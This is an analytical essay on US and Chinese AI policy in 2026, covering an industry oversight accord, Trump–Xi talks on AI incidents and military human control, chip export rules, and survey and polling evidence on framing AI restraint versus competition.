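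Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long dismissed AI risks as overblown. Two days after the essay appeared, he was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles when Trump joined him by phone for five minutes. "It's a hoax," Trump said of fears about AI, according to Garekar, and he assured the audience that robots would not take over the world. Amodei's plan threatened Nvidia's sales to China as well as demand from developers at home. The company had called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology.

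Trump described AI as a race and rejected calls to slow down. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland, adding that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. On social media he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them, and said the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he also called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead.

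Amodei tried to make restraint acceptable by agreeing that the lead over China mattered enormously. Trump also thought the lead mattered, but took this as a reason against restraint. He might have refused however Amodei framed the case, so one refusal is not enough evidence that the framing backfired. But it did not visibly help Amodei persuade the one listener who could have ordered a slowdown.

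According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman tried a different incentive, answering Trump indirectly by suggesting that the president could win a Nobel Peace Prize. Beijing took Amodei's language about China as proof of hostility. A foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering", and the Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook.

### Four layers and a new name

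On 29 September, seventeen days after the essay, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the accord's formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and lists the company signatories: Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The one-page document describes four layers of control.

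| Layer | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking other systems |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and see that someone fixes any problems |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent body assess whether the controls are working as intended |
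| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the auditors |

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, which leaves a gap in the third layer. An auditor who checks that a company's controls work as the company intended could still approve weak controls. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to do more, examining training as it happened and reporting incidents.

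The signatories justified these measures mainly as a way to build trust. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they said every company should develop its technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". Zuckerberg said the accord should make people more confident that the technology would work as intended. Sullivan could have said the same in 2024, but in his railway example the companies had to buy the brakes.

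The accord is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as self-policing. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance, who in Paris had mocked worries about safety, now praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Companies that keep their promises will spend money on auditors and may find problems that delay a model, but nothing in the accord's four layers sets a pace or requires anyone to withhold a model that fails. This helps explain how Huang, who thought the risks exaggerated, and Amodei, who thought them urgent, could both sign it. The signatories did add that turning the steps into law might make sense as the technology developed.

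That same day Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications and non-statutory documents wherever the law allowed. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the change was meant to capture the technology's promise and rapidly advancing capabilities. Officials had 60 days to propose a federal definition.

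The order contains no restraint. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people, and Garekar mentions proposals in Washington to ban it. Under the new vocabulary, a demand to ban superintelligence sounds like a demand to ban all AI, including the chatbots people already use. There is no evidence that Trump intended this, but supporters of a ban will need longer to explain what they mean.

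On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and ensure that America "continues to lead the World". It is due to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by then. Amodei still rejected a pause, in part because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also still wanted export controls, but he welcomed the White House's agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

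Amodei also defended Anthropic's building of powerful models by arguing that a leading company can pull others toward better safety practices, though he conceded that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic can set an example from second place, which Amodei partly admits. The speed limits in the new proposal would be real restraint if Congress enacted them, but until then only developers that volunteer will act on the essay.

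### Whether race language defeats its purpose

Abiri calls the belief that a country must drop safeguards to win the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it rests on three false promises: that a lead will last, that deregulation speeds up innovation, and that the country will be safer as a result. Each government cites the other's progress as a reason to remove safeguards, and both end up more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that nobody controls. He argues well that a lead won't last, but his case on innovation is weaker, because good rules can help companies but not every rule does.

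Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who has written with Transformer's staff about the race, calls the idea of a race toward decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and focuses on using AI across the economy. If American leaders talk and act as though China is racing for supremacy, they may persuade it to start racing. Samm Sacks, an American researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails.

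The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of this danger from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the value of winning is one of the factors that decide whether two rivals hold back. A simpler version shows why it matters. Suppose that racing ahead alone would bring a country a gain of *W*, but would raise by *p* the chance of losing control of AI, at a cost of *C*. Holding back is the better choice if

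*W* < *p* × *C*.

If losing control would do 1,000 units of harm and racing adds a 2% risk of it, the expected loss from racing is 20. A country that values winning at 10 will therefore hold back. If its leaders believe winning is worth 500, they will race unless the added risk exceeds 50%. The slogan "Whoever wins AI, wins" presents *W*, the value of winning, as close to its maximum. It can change what voters expect of their leaders and what the rival thinks those leaders will do, even though it can't change what winning is really worth.

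Transformer argues that companies have promoted this language because it serves their interests. In 2018 Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind China. OpenAI's proposals for the 2025 Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of everything from data centres to looser copyright rules. Transformer's main funder, a foundation with close links to Anthropic, has its own interests in AI policy. But Transformer's examples are public, and it also criticises Anthropic's chief executive.

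Defenders of talk about winning reply that no other argument persuades policymakers in Washington. Samm Sacks calls it "an open secret in DC" that attaching the word China to anything will get it done. If so, safety advocates who refuse to talk about winning leave the most effective argument to their opponents. The texts of the past two years allow a rough test, because if the defenders are right, more talk of winning should go with more restraint.

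| Text | How it presents winning | What it required of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Trusted systems help America lead | Nothing compulsory |
| *Winning the Race*, July 2025 | America must dominate AI | Nothing |
| Commerce Department letter, June 2026 | No public claim | Cut off foreign users |
| Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | A lead leaves time for safety | Evaluators at Anthropic, by its own choice; limits on pace only proposed |
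| White House Accord, September 2026 | Safe AI earns trust | Voluntary controls and audits, with no set delay |
| Renaming order, September 2026 | A new era led by America | Nothing |

Biden's memorandum and the accord contain safety work but hardly any restraint on developers. The Action Plan and the renaming order place no restraint on developers, and the plan's talk of trust and reliability doesn't add any. Amodei calls for real restraint in his essays but lacks the power to impose it. Six documents are too few to prove much, and governments may use the language of winning when they have already decided against restraint.

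Arguments about China helped win the chip controls, which targeted China, but opponents also used them against proposed rules that would have bound American developers. In 2024 a campaign paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead. The governor gave other reasons for vetoing the bill, so the warning may not have decided the outcome, but competition with China was at least as easy to cite against the bill as for it.

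The Fable 5 letter is the best evidence for the defenders, even though nobody presented it to the public as a way to win. Officials worried about a model's safeguards had no American safety law to enforce, but they could act within days because Congress had passed a law to keep technology away from foreigners.

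## Talking to Beijing "because we are in the lead"

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, this was still the two governments' only concrete understanding on AI as a new round of talks approached in 2026.

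Biden gave up almost nothing by making the statement. Three weeks earlier he had told American agencies to keep people involved in decisions about nuclear weapons, so he was inviting Xi to accept a rule the United States had already set for itself. A critic at home would have had to argue that software should be allowed to launch American missiles. Outsiders do not know whether Xi gave up anything, because they do not know what the Chinese military would otherwise have done.

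The wider talks on AI achieved less. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to hold them, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024, with results that Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes as modest. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing treated the talks as one way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The talks lapsed after the change of president. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, said he urged Trump's incoming team to continue them but found little interest, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

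### Beijing in May: an agreement to talk

Trump's officials changed their minds in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that exposed serious weaknesses in software. The model alarmed both Washington and Beijing, and officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Relations were otherwise hardly friendly. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that Trump's science adviser had accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI.

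On 14 May, the day Trump and Xi met, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead". Avcioglu (2026) reported that he doubted they would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead. Bessent promised a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. In the same interview, which AsiaOne also covered, he said the United States would put in "US best practices, US values" and then "roll those out to the world".

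The White House left AI out of its main account of the meeting, the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which dealt with aircraft, beef and soybeans. China's Foreign Ministry also left it out of its main account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Five days later, in answer to a question, a ministry spokesman said the leaders had agreed to hold government-to-government talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes him calling the countries "two leading AI powers". The agreement in May was therefore to hold talks, and Bessent's protocol described what he hoped they would produce.

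### Washington in September: a channel, then a refusal

Bessent led the preparations for the next summit. In a 16 September statement to Curi and Caputo (*U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026), he again began by claiming that the United States was the leader in AI, then said it was open to discussing how to avoid shared risks. After meeting Chinese officials in New York, he said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of incidents.

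On the morning of 24 September, before receiving Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi then said that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to develop and manage AI for good and keep it under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

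The governments did agree to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would meet again by November, and they promised a direct channel for AI incidents. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the White House's wording. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody said which incidents would count or what one side would have to tell the other. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, for example, Washington could decide that the channel didn't cover it.

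The White House also announced that both countries would use Trump's term "super intelligence", which he would soon impose on his own government. Beijing's response was cooler, polite about the term but committing China to nothing. A spokesman said that China attached importance to the American position and respected Washington's choice of wording, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*.

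The day after the White House published these results, Trump told reporters he would "rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot". He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report. He also said the country would not put on the brakes, and that "they" wanted to stop American progress. Al Jazeera interpreted "they" as people in the United States who wanted AI to slow down, while Antena 3, in *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI*, interpreted it as Beijing.

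Trump's refusal to "integrate" did not cancel the channel he had just agreed to, because a country can warn a rival about an accident without building models together. But anyone who heard only his remarks would have concluded that the two governments had agreed on nothing.

### Shenzhen in November: humans in military decisions

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that Americans "should harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, and that the two countries could show how to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command. In May he had said that China was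 talking because the United States was in the lead. Now he added that leaders have duties, which was close to what Xi had said in September.

A few days later the Commerce Department issued new limits on Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres. Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November. Two days later Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. They were cordial and at one point held hands on an escalator.

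On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on the military use of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways in one interview. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The first version would require a person to take part each time a drone's software chose a target, while the second would let a commander approve an offensive in the morning and leave the targets to the software for the rest of the week.

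China's account was vaguer still. Global Times (2026), citing the state news agency, reported Xi as saying that the two sides should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The Czech site Centrum.cz noted in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that Beijing had not mentioned limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The evidence for a promise about military AI is therefore what an American treasury secretary said on television. He may well have reported the conversation accurately, but Beijing could later deny having promised anything about weapons without contradicting its own account.

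The incident channel had not advanced much either. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the governments had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, but that it remained unclear what it would cover and how it would work.

| Meeting in 2026 | What both governments confirmed | How American leaders described it | How Beijing described it |
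|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 14 May | They would hold talks on AI | Possible because the United States leads | A task for two leading AI powers |
| Washington, 24 September | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | Bessent: a way to avoid shared risks. Trump: no brakes and no integration | Capable countries have a responsibility to manage AI |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Only the general aim of human control | No major military operation without a human | AI under human control, with no mention of the military |

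As of early December, Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit near Miami, which TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December. They also have tariffs to settle there, because their trade truce expires on 10 January, and that leaves less time to discuss AI.

### Xi and the responsible power

Xi also presents caution as a sign of strength when he pairs capability with responsibility. Only a country with powerful AI can be responsible for it, so he implies that China is among the leading AI powers. Bessent's version depends on one country being ahead of the other, but Xi can treat both as leaders without saying which is ahead.

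Xi's account of caution also helps him argue against American export controls. Hindustan Times' *Trump hails Xi meet as ‘very productive’* reported that, according to the Foreign Ministry, he told Trump the right course was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". If Washington took that advice, Chinese companies would get better chips.

Xi has not offered to slow down. In the week of Amodei's first essay, the Foreign Ministry called for "open and inclusive development" and objected to American companies' calls to slow down, so Trump was partly right that China also wanted to leave AI where it was. A call for human control commits a government to very little until someone defines control. It still deserves to be taken seriously. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could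 contain the technology.

Abroad, the framing made Xi look like the more careful of the two men. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* contrasted his "more measured tone" with Trump's dismissal of the danger, and The Business Times' *'Under human control'* drew the same contrast. Trump made the contrast easy to draw by promising no guardrails on the morning of the summit.

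The effect of Xi's words on his standing at home is much harder to judge, because outsiders rarely learn what his senior colleagues think. They probably had little to object to, since he had accepted no published limit on Chinese AI.

### Does leading make the talks cheaper?

If a nervous supporter asks why the president is discussing AI with a rival, Bessent can reply that the rival is behind and America is setting the terms. Eisenhower used America's larger nuclear stockpile in much the same way in 1953.

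The 2026 talks are poor evidence that claiming to be in the lead helped, because they met little visible resistance. Congress did not have to approve them. At the September summit, lawmakers and AI executives were pressing Trump to pursue a safety framework with Xi, and the pressure to be tougher on China was about its reported help to Iran. Trump could presumably have announced an incident channel without claiming to be ahead.

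The bigger difficulty is that Trump drew the opposite conclusion from America's lead. Bessent said the lead allowed America to talk, but four months later Trump said it was a reason not to "open it up". The two positions can be reconciled by considering how much each kind of exchange would reveal. A rival would learn little about building a model from a warning that one had escaped, more from testing methods, and a great deal from joint development. A country that cares most about its lead will agree to exchange warnings, hesitate to exchange testing methods and refuse joint development. That was roughly American policy at the end of November, although Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods was already at the limit of what Trump's rule would allow.

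The argument also creates trouble if the lead shrinks. Suppose that talks are worth *V* to the country, and that the political damage from holding them is *K* − *sL*, where *L* is the lead in months and *s* is how much each month of it calms the critics. The president can afford to talk when

*V* > *K* − *sL*.

With invented values of 10 for *V*, 15 for *K* and 1 for *s*, the talks are worthwhile only if the lead is more than five months. A lead of six and a half months, about what ChinaTalk estimated, is enough. If China narrows the gap to four months, the damage rises to 11 and the talks are no longer worthwhile, even though a runaway model would be just as dangerous as before, and perhaps more, since two closely matched countries have more reason to cut corners. A president who had defended the talks on the basis of the shared danger would not face this problem, because that reason does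 not depend on who is ahead.

Bessent came close to saying this himself when he doubted that the talks would be the same if China were ahead. He probably meant that China would see no need for them. But if the gap closed, an American hawk could quote him and ask why the talks were continuing.

The lead also seems unlikely to explain why the talks began. The United States was ahead throughout 2025, but Trump's officials showed little interest in talks. Xi's government had already been willing to meet Biden's in 2024. The obvious change in the spring of 2026 was Mythos, which frightened both sides. Bessent could answer that Mythos also made the American lead clearer and so persuaded Beijing to talk. Both explanations fit the dates, but only fear explains why Washington changed its mind too.

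### What Beijing hears

Beijing also hears boasts meant for Americans. Bessent's remark in May could reassure it a little, since a government that feels safely ahead has less reason to take risks. But he also said it was "of utmost importance" to keep the lead, and in November he called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington would talk only while China was behind, and would work to keep it there. China's sensible response would then be to catch up before accepting any lasting limit.

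China has been trying to replace American chips since long before Bessent gave the interview, and the export controls gave it a much stronger reason to do so than anything he said. In November Bessent himself reported that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could legally buy, because they were building their own. He thought they were probably many years behind.

Talk about winning limits both governments in the same way. Sarah Kreps, whose work explains why doves have to concede more to get their treaties ratified, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have "professed the value of AI for global competition". She thought this made aggressive joint action very difficult.

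### Did either side give anything up?

Talking is not restraint under the definitions used here, because a government can talk and still do everything it did before. A channel for reporting incidents comes closer to restraint, because a country that reports an accident reveals a weakness. But the governments have left themselves free to decide what to report.

The military understanding could become real restraint if it stopped either army from handing decisions to software, but it seems to have changed little for the Americans. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, while making sure the systems they used were controllable and preserving clear lines of accountability, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Officers could read that as already requiring at least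 the weaker form of what Bessent announced in November. China's plans are not public. Until someone shows that one of the two armies had meant to remove people from these decisions, it is safest to conclude that neither side made a concession.

The two governments did adopt some of each other's language. The Asia Group pointed out in *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* that in May the White House adopted Xi's new phrase for the relationship, "constructive strategic stability". The White House said then that the relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity". By September it had added "respect" to the front of that list, and Xi used the same three words. Each government could show its own public a phrase that the other had accepted, or at least had not rejected. The phrases are easy to accept because they are vague. The Council on Foreign Relations,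 in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, argues that the two sides define "constructive strategic stability" differently.

Chips are the only thing of obvious value that the United States made available to China. Around the May summit, the Commerce Department reportedly let about ten Chinese companies buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, a figure given by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai. The total would be as many as 750,000 chips. Bessent said at the time that he knew nothing of the approvals, and no report links them to the AI talks. If the approvals were a concession, Chinese companies made very little use of them.

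### The chip rule: a side payment or a separate policy?

The November rule closed a gap in the export controls. Chinese companies could not freely buy the best American chips, but they could rent them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Under the rule, an exporter or data centre needs a licence if a Chinese company will get access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The limit covers chips already installed abroad as well as new ones. The rule also requires licences for many shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. Lawyers expected it to take effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

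The rule's timing and authorship both suggest a concession to hawks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Commerce Department to issue it. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, was also running the talks with China, so he was offering Beijing a dialogue while cutting off its access to rented chips.

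But a side payment has to go to someone who gives something in return. Nobody has reported that hawks in Congress or the administration asked for the rule as a condition of the talks, or that they dropped an objection after they got it. They also had no treaty to block. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes the Commerce Department's unusual announcement as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. That disagreement was about chips and would have happened without a summit.

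The rule also had separate causes. The Commerce Department had already supported a bill that would have given it clearer authority over remote access, and lawyers had been waiting for the rule for some time. A scandal over alleged Chinese spying around Nvidia, which Beijing called a smear, had broken days earlier and may have affected the timing. Chinese ministries protested against the rule, but Beijing's account of the meeting did not mention it.

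In July, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander had recommended this kind of separation in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), with the talks limited to a modest exchange on technical risks and export controls excluded. A government that follows this advice can look both tough and cooperative in the same week. On the present evidence, the chip rule was separate policy. It may still have protected Trump and Bessent from the charge of softness, since it is hard to accuse officials of appeasing China three days after they cut off its access to rented chips. The drawback of excluding the controls is that the United States cannot offer to relax them in return for a verifiable Chinese promise, even though relaxing them is one of the few things it could offer that Beijing openly wants.

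## What experiments and polls show about the wording

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of a leader's words, which historical cases such as Kennedy's cannot do. Political scientists have mostly used them to study leaders who back down from a threat. Pollsters have asked Americans in many different ways whether AI safety should come before staying ahead of China, and the differences between their results are also evidence about wording.

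### A president who says the facts have changed

In 2012 Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested one of the most common excuses for backing down from a threat, which is that new information has come in. Their respondents read about a president who threatened to send troops against an invading country and then kept them at home. Some also read that the president had received new information suggesting the conflict was not in America's interest, and that military experts agreed. Of that group, 39% approved of the president, compared with 33% of people who read about a president who had stayed out from the start. The gap was small enough to be chance, but the president with this excuse did no worse than one who had never made the threat.

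Levy and colleagues included the same excuse in their 2014 survey and found a much larger effect.

| What the president did | Approval with no explanation | Approval with new information |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened to send troops, then did not | 29% | 65% |
| Promised to stay out, then sent troops | 41% | 51% |

The explanation raised the popularity of the president who backed out by 36 points, more than the 22 points he had lost by breaking his word. He ended up 14 points more popular than a president who promised to stay out and did. The president who went in after promising to stay out gained only 10 points from the explanation, roughly what he had lost by breaking his word.

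The excuse combined fresh intelligence with the agreement of military experts. In a smaller follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the two separately and found that each helped on its own, though the intelligence helped slightly more. The experts' agreement resembles the support the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave Kennedy in 1963, except that the leader in the survey didn't have to make concessions to get it.

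An explanation of this kind probably can't achieve much more than the 36 points. The story gave respondents the new information as fact, whereas a real president can only claim to have it, and opponents will dispute the claim the same day. The sample, which Levy and colleagues recruited online, was also young, with 86% under 44, compared with 44% of American adults, although the results looked similar across subgroups.

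Evers, Fisher and Schaaf came closer to testing words alone in *Is there a Trump effect?* (2019), because the justification they tested gave no new information. A president who backed down from a threat said only that doing so was in America's interest. That justification reduced the penalty for backing down for both Donald Trump and Barack Obama, even among Democrats. Kennedy also appealed to the national interest in 1963, so the experiment partly supports his choice of argument, but he was defending a treaty and had no broken threat to explain.

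Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, concluded that presidents can change the size of the audience cost through rhetoric alone, before any fighting starts. A president who expects to compromise therefore has a reason to use mild words early in a crisis.

A leader can also back down partway by substituting a milder action for the one threatened, such as sanctions in place of military force. *Backing up, not backing down* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) studies this substitution and presents it as a way to reduce the penalty for backing down completely. It changes the policy as well as its description, so it resembles a side payment more than a speech. Kennedy's promise to keep testing underground worked in a similar way.

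*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a replication that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, repeated Levy and colleagues' experiment in the summer of 2021 and cast doubt on one of its results. Respondents again punished a president who failed to carry out a threat, but they were no less supportive of one who promised to stay out of a conflict and then went in. If that is right, a leader who announces restraint and later abandons it may lose little approval. Announcing restraint would then be less risky at home, but a rival would have less reason to believe it.

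### What Chinese respondents accepted

In 2015 Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston ran a survey experiment in China about an imagined conflict with Japan. They wanted to know whether public anger would stop China's leaders from backing down. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, identified four ways in which leaders might calm the public:

- invoking China's identity as a peaceful nation
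- stressing what war would cost the economy
- accepting mediation by the United Nations
- threatening Japan with economic sanctions in place of force

The first two are arguments a leader can add to a decision already made, while mediation and sanctions are different policies. The sanctions resemble Lin-Greenberg's substitution. Quek and Johnston also point to evidence that Chinese leaders may prefer more flexibility in a crisis. If so, all four would be useful to them.

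Like Xi's claim that capable countries have a responsibility to control AI, the argument from peaceful identity lets a leader describe restraint as what a country like China naturally does. The experiment suggests that the Chinese public might accept this, though people in China may hesitate to tell a stranger that they disapprove of their leaders. The experiment provides less evidence about Xi's senior colleagues, whose views matter more to him.

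American military threats had the opposite effect in the same study and may have made respondents more hostile. But *Untying hands* (Quek, 2021) found that a state can make it easier for a rival's public to accept a retreat by offering reassurance, appealing to shared norms or making a counterthreat. The counterthreat result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding, though one difference is that the threats in the earlier study came from the United States, an outsider in the quarrel between China and Japan.

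For AI, this means Bessent's remarks could affect how hard it is for Xi to make a concession, and Xi's remarks could do the same for Trump. An American official who tells a home audience that China is talking because it is behind gives Xi no reassurance and no norm he can cite.

### From a broken threat to an arms limit

A president who signs an arms limit usually has to explain the concession itself. Appealing to the national interest or citing new information can help, but the experiments measured only how much they helped leaders explain a broken threat.

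A limit also lasts for years, much longer than a retreat in a crisis. Respondents in these surveys gave their opinion minutes after reading the story, but Carter's critics were still using the B-1 against him three years after he cancelled it. And the people who lose from a limit, such as weapons designers or a company with chips to sell, know exactly what they are losing. In the invented crises, few people lose money or a job when the troops stay at home.

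The results fit AI best where a leader has already promised not to hold back. Trump said in September 2026 that the country would not put on the brakes, so he would break his word if he later agreed to a slowdown. He could then cite new information, and plausible examples from that year include the weaknesses that Mythos exposed and the attack on Hugging Face. Other Republicans could hardly deny these events, though they could dispute their implications.

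### Three messages about an arms race

An early experiment on AI and China appeared in January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) told all their American respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. They then assigned some respondents to read one of three versions of a short news article. The first said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior National Security Council official. The second warned that an arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

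Everyone then judged two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if that made the arms race worse. The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". The second is unusually close to a question about a concession as defined here.

On average, respondents weakly agreed with both statements. Their answers to the two were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so those who wanted cooperation were barely more likely to oppose military spending. The articles changed little, except that the warning with Musk's quotation lowered agreement with military investment by 27% on the researchers' measure. Neither the appeal to stay ahead nor the appeal to common humanity had a clear effect, although the latter contained the same warning about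 war.

The difference between Musk and Hawking is weak evidence about the speakers' influence, because their quotations also differed in content. The weak result for the call to stay ahead is more interesting, because leaders who talk about winning assume that it moves people. The call may have had little effect because respondents had already read about an arms race in the introduction. The experiment also used news articles about a general policy rather than a president's appeal to accept particular terms.

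### Is leadership important, and compared with what?

Between 22 and 28 June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Forty-three percent called it extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose one of the top two answers, by 54% to 34%.

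RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, had asked 2,000 Americans a similar question in spring 2025. They rated the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, and 72% gave it at least a 6. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) called this a "resounding yes" to the idea that the country must win.

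Much of the apparent fall in enthusiasm from 72% to 43% within about a year comes from which answers each organisation counted. Pew's figure is 77% if "somewhat important" answers are included. RAND's conclusion also goes further than its question supports, because a person who gives leadership an 8 might give safety a 9, and RAND did not report any rating of safety.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, just after Trump received Xi in Washington. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 54%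 of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly.

Other pollsters made people choose. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports the result of a Fox News poll that did so in December 2025. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey by Change Research, the polling company where Swartz works. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports the results of a series of such choices. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (The Straits Times) covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended eight days after Amodei's first essay.

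| Poll | Who answered | The cautious option | The other option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Registered voters | A careful approach, to manage risks | Rapid progress, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Change Research, 3–7 April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if this might give China the lead | Fewer rules | A majority for stricter rules |
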